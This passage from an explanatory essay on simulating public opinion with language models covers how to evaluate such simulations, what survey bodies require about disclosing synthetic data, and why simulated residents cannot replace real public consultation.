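Tests that use votes should compare the simulation with a prediction based on party alone. If a senator votes with the party on 950 of 1,000 occasions, predicting the party line every time is right 95 per cent of the time but never identifies a rebellion. A simulation that predicts 60 rebellions, 25 of which happen, is right only 94 per cent of the time. But a rebellion it predicts has a 42 per cent chance of happening, compared with 5 per cent for a random vote, so the party's leaders would learn more from the simulation despite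 its lower overall accuracy. Testers should also compare the simulation with predictions based on the senator's past votes on similar bills, which may identify the same rebellions without a language model.

The model's training data may also include the outcome, as it can include a famous author's views. A current model simulating a justice in a 2015 case was very probably trained on the ruling, so success on older cases is weak evidence that it can predict future ones.

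### What the survey profession advises

Professional bodies can make it harder to pass off simulated answers as real ones, though they can't make the simulations accurate. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) already requires its members to disclose how they recruited their respondents and how many they had. A firm that presented 1,000 simulated answers as 1,000 interviews would break that rule. ESOMAR, an international association for market research, revised its code with the International Chamber of Commerce in 2025 to call for openness about AI and synthetic data. It also publishes questions for buyers to ask sellers of AI-based research.

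*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on AI that AAPOR commissioned, appeared in May 2026. Its authors include researchers from Gallup, Pew, the Census Bureau and several universities. AAPOR's council reviewed and accepted the report, but the opinions are the authors' own, so it is advice to the profession rather than a new rule.

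Pew Research Center has a stricter policy, under which its survey results come only from real people and it doesn't simulate public opinion with AI (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI*). Pew accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but says the point of polling is to ask real people about their views. That is partly a claim about what a poll is, and more accurate simulations wouldn't refute it.

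Disclosure helps a buyer only if the seller does more than label the results "synthetic". The transit agency would need to know which model and source material the seller used, how many real people answered the same question, and how large the simulations' errors were for bus riders and for the county as a whole.

### Testing a questionnaire, measuring opinion, consulting the public

Simulations are easiest to defend as a way to test a draft questionnaire. A 2024 presentation to the FCSM, the US government's committee on survey methods, used 1,024 real responses to explore whether simulated replies could help researchers test open-ended questions. If 200 simulated residents interpret "regular bus user" in three different ways, an agency can reword the question before paying for interviews. But simulations may miss confusing wording, because a model may easily understand a sentence that would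 confuse a tired person on the phone. The agency should still try the questionnaire on a few real residents.

Political campaigns are considering a similar use of simulated people. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli discusses when parties can use simulated focus groups. A party that uses one to find weak points in a leaflet can check the simulation's findings by showing the leaflet to real voters. But a party that uses one to decide which voters to ignore may never find out that the simulation was wrong about them.

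Weatherby and Recht, two critics quoted in Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, warn of a further risk, that publishing simulated polls may "influence public opinion itself". A headline that only 30 per cent support the bus tax might discourage supporters from campaigning. It could also enter the training text of later models, which would then predict low support partly because an earlier model did. An inaccurate human poll can also discourage people, but its answers come from people rather than a model.

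Consultation is different again, because it can reveal problems as well as measure opinion. Suppose the agency plans to shorten the number 9 route, and its simulations correctly predict that 58 per cent of residents will accept the change. At a public meeting, Dorothy points out that the new turning place floods every spring, which she knows from her years as a dispatcher. Flooding never came up in her interview, so her simulation could not have produced this objection.

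The meeting would matter even if Dorothy had nothing new to say, so better source material would not make the simulation an adequate substitute. Residents who have had a hearing can hold officials to their promises and tell the newspaper if the agency ignored them. They may also change their minds after hearing a neighbour. Even a simulation that predicted every vote would not justify cancelling an election, because voting gives people power over the result. The same reasoning applies to consultation, though it gives people much less power than a vote. American law partly reflects this by requiring most federal agencies to let interested people comment before a new rule takes effect.

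This argument does not rule out using simulations before a meeting. If a simulated resident raises a good objection to the new route, the planners can check it on its merits, but they can't count it as a real resident's objection.

The best argument for going further is that real consultation leaves many people out. Meetings attract people with free evenings and strong opinions. Surveys often miss people who are homeless, in prison or unable to speak the survey's language. Even a rough simulation of the night-shift cleaners who depend on the number 9 might seem better than nothing if the agency would otherwise not hear from them.

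A simulation might sometimes help, for instance by prompting a planner to ask when the night shift ends. But simulations are a poor substitute for these groups' opinions. Ratto found that models were less accurate for disadvantaged groups, and that assuming a group thinks like everybody else worked better than asking a model about it. The correction described above can't help, because it needs real answers from these groups, and nobody has any. A simulated cleaner could also make the problem worse by letting the agency report that it had considered cleaners' views.
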